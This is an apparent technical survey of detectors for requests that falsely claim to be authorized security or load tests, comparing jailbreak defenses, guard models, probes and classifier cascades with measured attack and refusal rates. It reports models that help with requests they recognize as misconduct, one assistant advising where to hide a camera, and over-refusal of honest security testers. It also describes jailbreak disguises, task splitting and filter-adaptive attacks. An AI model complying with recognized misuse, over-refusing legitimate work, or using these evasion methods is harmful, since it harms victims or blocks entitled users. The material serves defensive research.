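The eight models often helped with requests they could identify as misconduct. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them directly whether a request involved misconduct, the models identified 92 percent of the improper requests, but they refused only 58 percent when given the same requests as tasks. For the best-hidden versions, the figures were 91 and 33 percent. So a detector shouldn't treat a model's compliance with a request as evidence that the model can't identify it as misconduct. Asking the model directly isn't enough on its own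 either, because the models also classified about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct.

### Why a claim can raise suspicion

It can be correct to distrust people who say they have permission, even when most of them are telling the truth. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that 30 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the others include a claim of authorization. The claim then appears in 30 harmful requests and 495 honest ones. About 5.7 percent of requests with the claim are harmful, compared with 1 percent of all requests, so a request with the claim is almost six times as likely to be harmful as the average request.

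Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of harm given the claim = odds of harm beforehand × (share of harmful senders who claim / share of other senders who claim).

The odds beforehand are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 30/5, or 6, so the new odds are 6 to 99, a probability of about 5.7 percent. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. If honest senders made the claim more often than harmful ones, the claim would count in the sender's favor.

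Higher suspicion does not always justify a different answer. The largest acceptable share of harmful senders, as calculated earlier, is *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is 10 times *B*, the limit is about 9 percent, and the service should still help people who claim authorization. If *H* is 50 times *B*, the limit is about 2 percent, and refusing them all would block 495 honest people to stop 30 harmful ones.

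A builder who ignores what people are asking for can also misread the same totals. Suppose all 100 harmful requests are among 1,000 requests for sensitive security work. Honest people are more likely to explain themselves when they ask for something sensitive, so 270 of the 900 honest senders in that group claim authorization, compared with 225 of the 9,000 who ask for ordinary things. The total is still 495 honest claimants, as before.

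Within the sensitive group, however, 30 of 300 claimants are harmful, which is 10 percent, the same share as among all 1,000 senders in the group. Once the detector has classified a request as sensitive, the claim gives no further evidence of harm. The apparent sixfold increase arose entirely because people make such claims when they ask for sensitive things.

A builder should therefore measure the ratio separately for each kind of core request. The four-cell design makes this possible in principle, but the builder chooses how many disguised requests to write for the cells, so the shares have to come from real traffic with trustworthy labels. The shares will also change, because claims that the service rewards attract imitators and honest senders will learn to say less if it penalizes claims.

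### Named features instead of one score

A detector can use all of these features and still give its operator only a single number. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that shows its intermediate judgments. It uses predicates, statements that can be true or false of a request and its answer, such as "the response refuses" or "the request mentions a dangerous subject in a benign context".

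A language model first drafts an answer. For each predicate, the system then compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "True" and "False" as the next word:

probability of the predicate = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

A program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with uncertain facts, combines these probabilities. If any rule for harmful help exceeds a threshold of 0.5, the model must refuse or rewrite the draft. If only a rule for over-refusal does, the model must answer helpfully. Otherwise the system recommends keeping the draft.

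In one example, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the draft response was a refusal. The system assigned a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was benign. The over-refusal rule requires both, so its probability is 0.867 × 0.621, or about 0.54, and the model answered the question. An operator can follow each step of this calculation, but multiplying uncertain judgments has a weakness, because two statements that each have a probability of 0.7 give only 0.49 and fall below the threshold. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are not calibrated, so statements scored at 0.7 may be true more or less often than 70 percent of the time.

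The system was tested on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. It used Phi-3 throughout, and a separate Qwen model assessed the final answers.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Over-refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Written policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Phi-3 judging its own draft against the policy | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

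Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and wrongly refused 23 more safe prompts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The comparison also uses only one setting for each method, so a stricter judge might have matched PL-Guard's results. Named predicates are therefore useful more for finding and correcting mistakes than for improving accuracy. Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 lowered both error rates, but increasing it from 16 to 24 changed neither.

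An operator could use the record to find which step caused a failure. In one case, a user asked for another person's official record, and the system put the probability that the request was harmful at only 6 percent. The rules worked correctly on that number, so the error was in the judgment that produced it. Chatterji and colleagues recommend adding predicates for other people's records and for the user's authorization. They also note that the answer, which directed the user to the responsible government office, was arguably safe regardless of XSTest's label.

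A detector for disguised test requests could record separately whether a request names an outside target, whether it involves concealment and whether the output fits the claimed test. It should also distinguish permission the sender claims to have from permission someone has confirmed, so that a rule can require confirmation before the model writes an exploit for a live server.

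## Judging the request with its framing removed

A rule that requires confirmed permission for some requests works only if the detector can tell what the sender is asking for underneath the explanation. One method is to remove the framing, score what remains, and bring back only the claims that the rule recognizes:

1. Split the message into framing, claims and core request.
2. Restate the core request as one plain sentence.
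3. Score that sentence alone.
4. Score the whole message.
5. Put the same framing around a harmless core request and score the result.
6. Apply the rule to the core request, counting a claim only if the rule names it.

Suppose a sender says that a client has approved a load test, and asks for a script that registers 300 accounts on a named company's live website. The load test is the framing, and the claims are that the company is a client and has approved the test. The restated core is "write a script that registers 300 accounts on this company's live website". It keeps the target and the number because they determine what the script does, and it avoids loaded words such as "fake" or "attack" because they would prejudge the answer.

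The harmless core should resemble the real one in form, such as a script that opens the same page once and records how long it takes to load. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might give these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Core request | Alone | With the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Register 300 accounts | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Time one page load | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The framing lowers the score of the mass registration request by 0.57, enough to bring it below the threshold. It also raises the score of the page timing request by 0.27, so an honest tester who explains her purpose gets a score ten times as high. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.89 to 0.05. A threshold of 0.33 would still separate them, but a small change in wording could push either one across it.

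Converting the scores to odds shows that something is wrong with the classifier. The framing divides the odds for the registration by about 21 and multiplies the odds for the page timing by about 14. If the claim were evidence of fixed strength about the sender, it would move both in the same direction. Its strength can differ between kinds of request, as the previous section explained, but a builder would need good data to believe that the same claim makes mass registration less suspicious and a page timing more so. More likely, the classifier is scoring the framing itself and gives almost any text containing it about 0.3.

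The service should therefore decide from the scores in the "alone" column. It answers the page-timing request. The registration script scores 0.92, so the service looks up what the rule allows for bulk registration. If the rule allows it with the owner's permission, the service should consider the claim that the company approved the test, but not the sender's job. Until someone confirms the approval, the service can offer a script that runs only against a local test copy.

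Only the core score is necessary for the decision. The other three scores show the builder where the classifier goes wrong, and the builder can calculate in advance the effect of common framings on harmless requests. Each of the published methods below carries out part of this procedure, but none produces all four scores.

### Stating the intention first

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach. The model first states the essential intention of the message. In a second turn, it answers the message with that statement in view and an instruction to follow its safety policy. The method adds a statement of the core request but leaves the framing in the conversation.

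The tests used eight models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are dated. On the five models with the weakest defenses, the method cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 72.7 to 3.79 percent. On one set of jailbreaks, it raised the average time per request across three small models from 13.2 to 19.5 seconds. A version that did both steps in a single pass took 12.6 seconds. It worked as well as two passes on Vicuna-13B, an open model, but let through 39.0 percent of the attacks on the weaker ChatGLM-6B, compared with 6.12 percent for two passes.

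Zhang and colleagues also replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random words. Even when every intention was wrong, fewer than 10 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded, so much of the protection did not depend on describing the request correctly. The researchers credit the format of the exchange, though the added reminder about safety policy could also explain the result. A builder who wants to know what a sender is asking for should check the extracted intentions directly, because a low jailbreak success rate does not show that they are accurate.

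### Working back from a draft answer

A sender writes the message but has less control over the model's answer. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that uses this difference. The protected model drafts an answer, and a second model reads only the draft and guesses what request produced it. The protected model then tries to answer the guessed request. If it refuses, the service refuses the original request as well. Otherwise the sender receives the original draft. For a false load test, the draft would be the registration script, and the guessed request would be for mass registration, without the story about a client.

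A wrong guess can cause a wrong refusal, so the method calculates how probable the draft would be as an answer to the guessed request. If the probability is too low, the method ignores the guess and releases the draft. This reduces over-refusal, but it also lets a harmful answer through when the second model cannot work out what request it answers.

The researchers tested 50 harmful requests on three models from 2023. Against an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, Vicuna-13B resisted 8 percent of attempts on its own and 94 percent with back-translation. The figure fell to 56 percent when the attacker could practice on the defended system, which is closer to the position of someone who can keep sending requests to a public service. The judge also counted any answer below the maximum harmfulness score of 10 as a successful defense, so some fairly harmful answers counted as successes.

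The method raised the average time on ordinary questions from 41.56 to 86.91 seconds. Checking only the first 20 tokens of the second answer for a refusal cut this to 49.86 seconds and lowered the defense rate on one attack only from 98 to 96 percent.

### Recognizing the disguise

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense called EDDF. A language model summarizes the disguise used in each known jailbreak, such as an invented role, and leaves out the harmful request. It stores these summaries, which the researchers call the essence of an attack, in a database. When a new message arrives, the model summarizes its disguise too and retrieves up to five similar entries. It uses them to work out the sender's actual question, then judges that question regardless of the framing.

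The harmless test requests included questions from XSTest and ordinary instructions placed inside jailbreak-style framing. The protected model was Qwen-Plus.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 42.40% | 8.30% |
| Intention analysis | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| EDDF without the final judgment | 35.41% | 36.29% |
| EDDF | 5.71% | 2.18% |

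Without the final judgment, EDDF flags any message whose disguise resembles a known one and rejects more than a third of harmless requests. A similar disguise is a reason to look closely at the core request, which still has to be judged. Intention analysis does almost as badly on harmless requests, probably because the jailbreak wording leads the model to wrongly classify the intention as harmful.

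EDDF needs at least two calls to a language model and a database search before the service can answer. It also depends on a capable model. With Llama 3.1 8B, 25.93 percent of attacks succeeded and EDDF rejected 17.17 percent of harmless requests. Even with Qwen-Plus, retrieving seven examples instead of five raised the share of harmless requests rejected from 2.18 to 10.21 percent. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that EDDF cannot stop disguises missing from the database. Most of the disguises in the tests were ciphers, scrambled text, foreign languages or invented scenes. One was a developer mode, but none was built around a false load test or penetration test.

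### Guard models that state the intent

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they classify a request. *RSafe* (2025) describes two stages, in which the model writes a rationale based on the policy and then reaches a verdict based on that rationale. The guard model in *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers harmless and harmful readings of a request, then chooses one of four labels. It refuses requests it labels completely harmful and rewrites those it labels borderline harmful, keeping the legitimate part. For example, it could change a request for a script to use on another company's website into a request for one to use on a test copy, but the service would have to tell the sender about the change.

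The new guard's largest version wrongly refused none of the harmless test requests, while GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard, misclassified 18.4 percent of them. The scoring favors the new guard. If it labels a harmless request borderline and rewrites it, that does not count as an error, whereas every wrong label from a two-label guard does. Four of the six test collections also supplied training requests. The new guard wrote an average of 231 tokens per request and GuardReasoner 292, but a guard that prints only a label needs far fewer.

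Yeo and Satapathy (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, instead train the protected model itself to infer a request's intent before answering. No type of attack in their tests succeeded more than half the time, and the model refused fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words. The inferred intentions also helped models without this training, so a service could use one model to extract the core request for another.

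*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method, SENTINEL. It compares short passages of the message with passages of the answer as the model writes it, and keeps those with similar meanings. The idea is that an answer reflects what the sender wants and leaves out most of the disguise. SENTINEL then uses the model's internal activity to score the remaining text for harm, and stops the answer if the score is too high.

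With SENTINEL, at most 4.67 percent of attacks of any type succeeded on Llama 3 8B, down from as many as 44.67 percent. However, the model also refused 29.70 percent of OR-Bench's requests, which sound risky but are safe, up from 7.44 percent. Its refusals of ordinary requests rose from 0.77 to 3.09 percent.

Chen and colleagues also simulated attackers with full access to the protected model, Vicuna-7B. These attackers could hide their intention from the matching step, but the answers tended to drift off topic or turn into nonsense. When the attackers forced the answers to stay on topic, their intention became visible again. At most 6.67 percent of the attacks succeeded in either case. This supports the idea that people can disguise their reasons more easily than the output they need. However, the paper, dated October 2026, tested only small models from 2023 and 2024.

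### Knowing the intent and acting on it

Tests on newer models suggest that a model can extract the harmful intent from a request and still help with it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) asked multimodal assistants, which accept images as well as text, to help with harmful requests and separately tested whether they understood the harm. They refused 50.2 percent of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4 percent of the others. Asked about secretly recording someone, Meta's Muse Spark refused and suggested getting consent. Gemini correctly identified the intention, the target and the loss of privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera.

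Meguimtsop and Acuna found a similar gap with research misconduct. A model may correctly describe a harmful request and then fulfill it, so a service should pass the request, restated without its framing, to a separate rule or classifier.

### Lost context

Removing the framing can make an honest test look like an attack. The site owner's request, reduced to "register several hundred accounts on a website", no longer shows that she owns the site, which is what makes it acceptable. Back-translation has the same weakness, because her script may not show who owns the site.

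The request, restated without its framing, should keep every detail that limits what the output can do, such as a local address or a cap on traffic. Facts about the sender go into the list of claims. Chatterji and colleagues make a similar separation in PL-Guard, which has some predicates for requests about hacking or phishing and others for defensive, historical or fictional contexts. A rule could then treat a defensive context as a reason to explain how malware works, but not as a reason to provide a working sample.

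The builder can also score the core a second time with the relevant claim stated as a fact. If the score for the registration script falls from 0.92 to 0.05 once the company's approval is assumed, the approval is worth checking. If it stays at 0.90, checking would probably waste time. The comparison shows whether a claim affects the score but not whether it is true, and it works only for facts that the rule's writers thought to include.

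### Extractors that guess wrong

An extractor may treat the framing as true and describe a mass registration as "helping with a load test". It may also invent an excuse. In an example from *ReasoningGuard* (2025), a user asked a model for an untraceable way to poison someone's food. The model's reasoning suggested that the user might be curious or writing fiction, though the request mentioned neither.

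The opposite error is to invent a bad intention. Back-translation makes this more likely because its instructions tell the second model to choose the most harmful request if several could have produced the answer. This is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but a registration script can always be read as harmful, so the site owner would often be refused.

Both errors are less likely if the extractor describes only what the output would do, not why the sender wants it. The builder can also require the extractor to quote the part of the message that supports each detail, which exposes invented details. The service can run a second extraction on the draft answer and send the case to a reviewer if the two disagree. But two extractors built on similar models may make the same mistake, and a message can contain instructions aimed at the extractor as well as the answering model.

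### Split and long requests

When someone divides a task into small steps, as GTG-1002 did, each message may seem harmless even with its framing removed. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on harmful computer tasks broken into such steps. None flagged more than 5 percent of the tasks from the first step alone. With all the steps joined, the best guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27.03 percent, and three sizes of the newer Qwen3Guard flagged between 15 and 17 percent.

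The remedy is to restate the core of the whole conversation after each message, describing what all the outputs would do together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) suggests this could help. When a short text stated a harmful request outright, the models behaved safely every time. When they had to piece the same request together from fragments, they behaved safely in only 52 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the reasoning required. An explicit restatement would turn the harder case into the easier one, if the extractor can put the pieces together. It can't do this if the sender spreads them over separate sessions or accounts, so detecting those requests requires evidence from outside the conversation.

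Longer texts make the problem worse. In the same study, safe behavior on openly stated requests fell only to 95 percent in texts of about 64,000 tokens, but the gap between openly stated and fragmented requests widened. A one-sentence summary of a long test plan can also leave out the single request to delete the logs.

For long messages, the extractor should list every action the sender asks for, and the detector should score each action and the whole list. This takes more compute and creates more chances for a false positive. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a harmless plan with 30 actions has a 26 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99³⁰).

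## Choosing and combining detectors

Scoring every action in a long test plan is practical only if each score takes little compute, and some detectors use thousands of times as much compute as others. Detectors also receive different information and make different mistakes when a request claims to be a test, so a service usually needs more than one.

### Small classifiers and guard models

A small text classifier, such as the BERT model that Hawkins and colleagues trained on jailbreaks, learns from labelled requests which words and phrases go with each class. It receives only the text of the request and can score it in a fraction of a second. It can recognize a claimed developer mode, but it will either miss a false load test or flag honest testers too. Whenever the rules change, the builder has to collect new examples and retrain it.

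A guard model with fixed categories, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is usually a larger language model trained to sort text under headings like violence or hate speech. It handles the meaning of whole sentences better than a small classifier does. But its categories describe subjects, not who owns a website, so it will tend to treat an owner testing their own site and an attacker flooding it alike.

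### Six filters against known attacks

Xin and colleagues compared six filters on 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, including malware, fraud and privacy. Each prompt had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. On plain prompts, with no jailbreak added, the filters performed as follows:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
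| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Prompt Guard and InjecGuard look for jailbreaks and planted instructions, so InjecGuard's low score on plain harmful prompts is expected. GradSafe analyzes gradients, which show how a model would change if it were trained to comply with the prompt. The researchers measured the times on a separate set of multi-turn attacks. Their table lists the times in seconds, but their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, which would be implausibly fast for a reasoning model such as o3.

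The team then ran ten published attack methods against seven models and concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every method. Prompt Guard's detections are weak evidence for this, because it also flagged every harmless counterpart. The conclusion still holds because o3 let through at most 9 percent of the samples for any combination of attack and model. It cost about $9,600 per million samples.

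Attackers succeed much more often when they know about the filter. In a preliminary test, one attack method succeeded 97.6 percent of the time with no filter and 28.4 percent of the time when the researchers added OpenAI's moderation service. When they let the method adjust its prompts until they also passed the filter, it succeeded 88.3 percent of the time, and the average number of rounds rose only from 2.03 to 3.42.

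The study does not show how the filters would handle a framing that reads like ordinary work. Its harmful prompts are openly harmful, and their counterparts ask for something else on the same subject. For example, one harmful prompt asks how to hack a cash machine with ransomware, and its counterpart asks how to access one remotely. A filter can often separate such pairs by the core request. No pair asks for the same script and changes only who owns the target, which is the difference between a genuine load test and a false one. Some indirect evidence suggests that natural wording helps an attacker. OpenAI's moderation service missed up to 39 percent of the samples from a method that rewrites the request and places it inside another scenario.

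### Models that read a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that take their rules from the operator. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), each model receives a written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies and assigns a label. The operator can read the reasoning and choose how much of it the model does. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that changing a rule takes hours instead of weeks.

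This flexibility is useful for handling requests that are presented as testing. The policy can state that a working exploit for a live server requires the owner's confirmed permission, and that a statement in the message does not count as confirmation. A guard model with fixed categories cannot accommodate such a rule. Reviewers can also read the model's written reasoning to see whether it relied on an unconfirmed claim.

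OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, for developers with too few examples to train one, and for uses where speed matters less than a good explanation. False testing claims meet the first two conditions, since honest and dishonest requests differ only slightly and there are few published cases.

However, the models are far from reliable. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger one was right 46.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 43.2 percent. A service with many rules may get better results by giving the model only the rule that applies. In the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that its policy-reading models can be slow and expensive to run. Chatterji and colleagues also measured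 a slowdown, from 12.3 seconds per prompt to 33.4, when their Phi-3 model judged its draft against a policy and repaired it.

### Training data from a written list

Anthropic uses written rules earlier in the process, to produce training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of allowed and prohibited kinds of content. The list is called a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits acquiring restricted chemicals.

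The list becomes a classifier in several steps:

1. A model without training to refuse writes requests that cover every category on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Programs and models translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreak styles.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
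5. The team adds ordinary requests collected from contractors, then trains one classifier on requests and another on answers.

The answer classifier scores the text after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of rewriting the examples.

A builder could use the same method to produce the four kinds of matched examples described earlier. The list might allow a load-testing script that works only on a local copy and prohibit one that accepts any address. The model would then write each request with and without a testing claim.

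The published results come from two systems. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for practical use.

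The researchers then built a version that needed less computing and had a longer list of allowed content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the computing required. Human attackers did not target this version in the study. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty program in which participants found one universal jailbreak.

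False positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. Security testers would probably see the same increase with a cyber version, because their honest requests most resemble the prohibited ones.

### Reading the request and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that separate classifiers for requests and answers share a weakness. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer text, and others produced answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the request. The team replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rereads it with each new part of the answer.

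Reading the request and the script together should help detect a false load test when the script contradicts the claim. For example, the request may mention only "my sign-up page" and the script may contain only a web address, but together they can show that the page belongs to another company. If the script fits the claim, reading both adds no evidence of deception.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

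| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reductions in computation are large and credible, but the differences in robustness are less certain because attackers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 high-risk weaknesses in the four systems. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, chance would still produce a result this favorable about one time in four. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

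Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes other than the new design, such as different thresholds.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate in a small group. If one request in 1,000 comes from a genuine tester and a system refuses half of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not show how the system would treat software testers.

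### Probes on a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Their probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. It detected attacks almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

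*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes for cyber misuse, and its results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probes score only the request. The tests included harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as asking for a code review or help with a security course. The researchers also had a model rewrite attacks as a natural part of a story. They compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to detect attacks.

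| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security requests | 7% | 14% |
| Flagged harmless security conversations | 11% | 20% |
| Missed plainly worded attacks | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks that developed over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks written into a story | 42% | 21% |

The probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, partly because of how the researchers set its threshold. They gave a false positive on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5 and a false positive on a harmless security request a weight of 2. They considered occasional flags on security requests acceptable. A service with many professional testers should give those flags more weight.

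The last row most closely resembles a disguised request. Both detectors missed far more attacks when the wording looked natural, although Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many as the probe.

The design of a probe also matters for long inputs, such as a test plan with a whole codebase attached. A simple probe that averages its score over the full text missed 99 percent of attacks in very long inputs. The selected probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, missed 3 percent. This probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Passing about 8 percent of requests on to Gemini 2.5 Flash made the overall error lower than with either detector alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

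### Cyber classifiers in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 presents them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also adjusts safeguards to a model's ability. It says Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Sonnet 5 has safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A tester can therefore get different answers to the same honest request from different models.

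Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyber tasks. The company acknowledges that its classifiers will still block some benign or borderline uses, but it lets everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This exception depends on the core request, so a tester who wants a code review doesn't need to claim permission.

Safeguards can also cancel out an improvement in the model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 performed somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but only comparably when safeguards were on. These results do not show how many of the blocked tasks a genuine tester would have needed.

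In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on that model trigger 85 percent less often than earlier ones. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of flagged tasks fell from 42 to 5 percent. Fewer flags could mean fewer false positives or more missed attacks, but thezvi notes little change in the measures of resistance to attack.

User complaints point to another kind of error. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 of Claude Code flagging apparently harmless content, including material from cybersecurity courses. Some users said that the system ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved when they used its API. If so, the classifier needed to receive the exemption, and better training would not have helped. We can't calculate a false positive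 rate for genuine testers from complaints or flag counts, because nobody knows how many testers sent requests without trouble.

### A sequence of detectors

A service can keep costs down by running detectors in sequence. A cheap detector checks everything, a more expensive one checks what the first flags, and a person reviews a few of the remaining cases. The first detector's threshold can be low because a flag only triggers another check. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first-stage probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic for the next stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the flagged exchanges.

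The average cost per request is

cost of the first stage + share flagged × cost of the second stage.

In the version with two exchange classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10 percent of traffic for the second to check. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average for the whole system is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77 percent of that. This is why replacing the first classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute saved so much.

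The first stage can also sort requests by topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that first checks whether content concerns biology, then sends relevant cases to a classifier that requires more compute. A similar filter could select requests for exploit code or bulk automation regardless of the sender's stated reason, so a claim of testing would have little effect on which requests reach the second stage. However, ordinary software work includes a lot of automation, so the second stage would have to process more requests.

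Kramár and colleagues let their probe clear low-scoring requests and flag high-scoring ones by itself, and send only the rest to a language model. This saves money, but it means the probe alone flags some requests from honest security researchers. A service that wants to protect these researchers should let the probe clear requests but not refuse them.

Later stages cannot catch a disguised request that the first stage clears. If the first stage catches 90 percent of disguised requests and the second catches 90 percent of those, the sequence catches 81 percent. The builder should therefore set the first stage's threshold using known disguised requests, including some written in ordinary working language.

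Human review is by far the most expensive stage. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and has the same flag and refusal rates as Anthropic's system. Reviewing the 500 refusals at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, a full day's work for five or six people. Reviewing all 55,000 exchanges that the probe flags would take almost 4,600 hours. Reviewers should focus on cases where a fact they can check would change the decision. They will rarely finish while the sender waits, so the service needs an interim answer, such as a script for a local test copy.

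Each stage also needs the right information:

- The first detector needs the whole conversation so far, and any action that an agent is about to take. The latest message may say only "now run it".
- The second detector needs the request and the draft answer, the core request restated without its framing, the rule for that kind of request, and any permission that the service has already confirmed.
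- The reviewer needs all of this, along with both scores, the passages that caused the flag, the account's relevant history and a list of claims marked as confirmed or unconfirmed.

### Detectors with the same blind spot

A second detector helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 100 disguised requests, and the service acts if either one flags a request. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 requests will get past both. If they miss the same 20, the second detector catches nothing new, and the service still has to deal with its false positives.

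Shared errors also affect honest testers when a service refuses a request only if two detectors flag it. If each detector wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine test requests for unrelated reasons, both will flag about 1 percent. If both react to the word "exploit", they may flag the same 10 percent, so the second detector would prevent no wrongful refusals.

Detectors are more likely to share mistakes when they use the same input. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) trained seven types of classifier on the same four features of users' language, and based its error analysis on messages that at least four of the seven misclassified. Changing the type of classifier cannot restore information that the four features leave out.

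Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although all of them were trained on similar data. A builder can check whether detectors have different weaknesses by comparing the disguised requests that each one misses.

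If all the detectors in a set work only from the conversation, none of them can determine whether the sender owns the server, however varied the set is.

### Comparison of detectors

| Detector | What it receives | Cost | Likely mistakes on testing claims | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | The request | Very low | Misses false claims in ordinary language, or flags testers for their vocabulary | Known jailbreaks, such as developer mode |
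| Guard model with fixed categories | The request, the answer or both | Low | Treats owners and strangers alike | Subjects prohibited for everyone |
| Model that reads a policy | The content and a written rule | High, often several seconds per case | Accepts an unconfirmed claim, or applies the rule too broadly | Second stage, especially for new rules |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer as the model writes it | Moderate | Misses a false claim if the answer fits it | Second stage, and stopping an answer partway |
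| Probe | The protected model's activations | Almost none | Flags harmless security work, and misses attacks in natural-looking text | First stage |
| Human reviewer | The full record, including confirmed facts | Minutes of work per case | Believes a convincing story if nobody has checked it | A few cases that depend on a fact someone can check |

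## Checking a claim against evidence outside the message

A website's owner and someone who wants to flood it with traffic can send the same message. To tell them apart, the service needs evidence that neither can create just by typing, such as proof of control over the website.

### What a service can check

| Fact | Possible check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID and a live photo | What the person plans to do |
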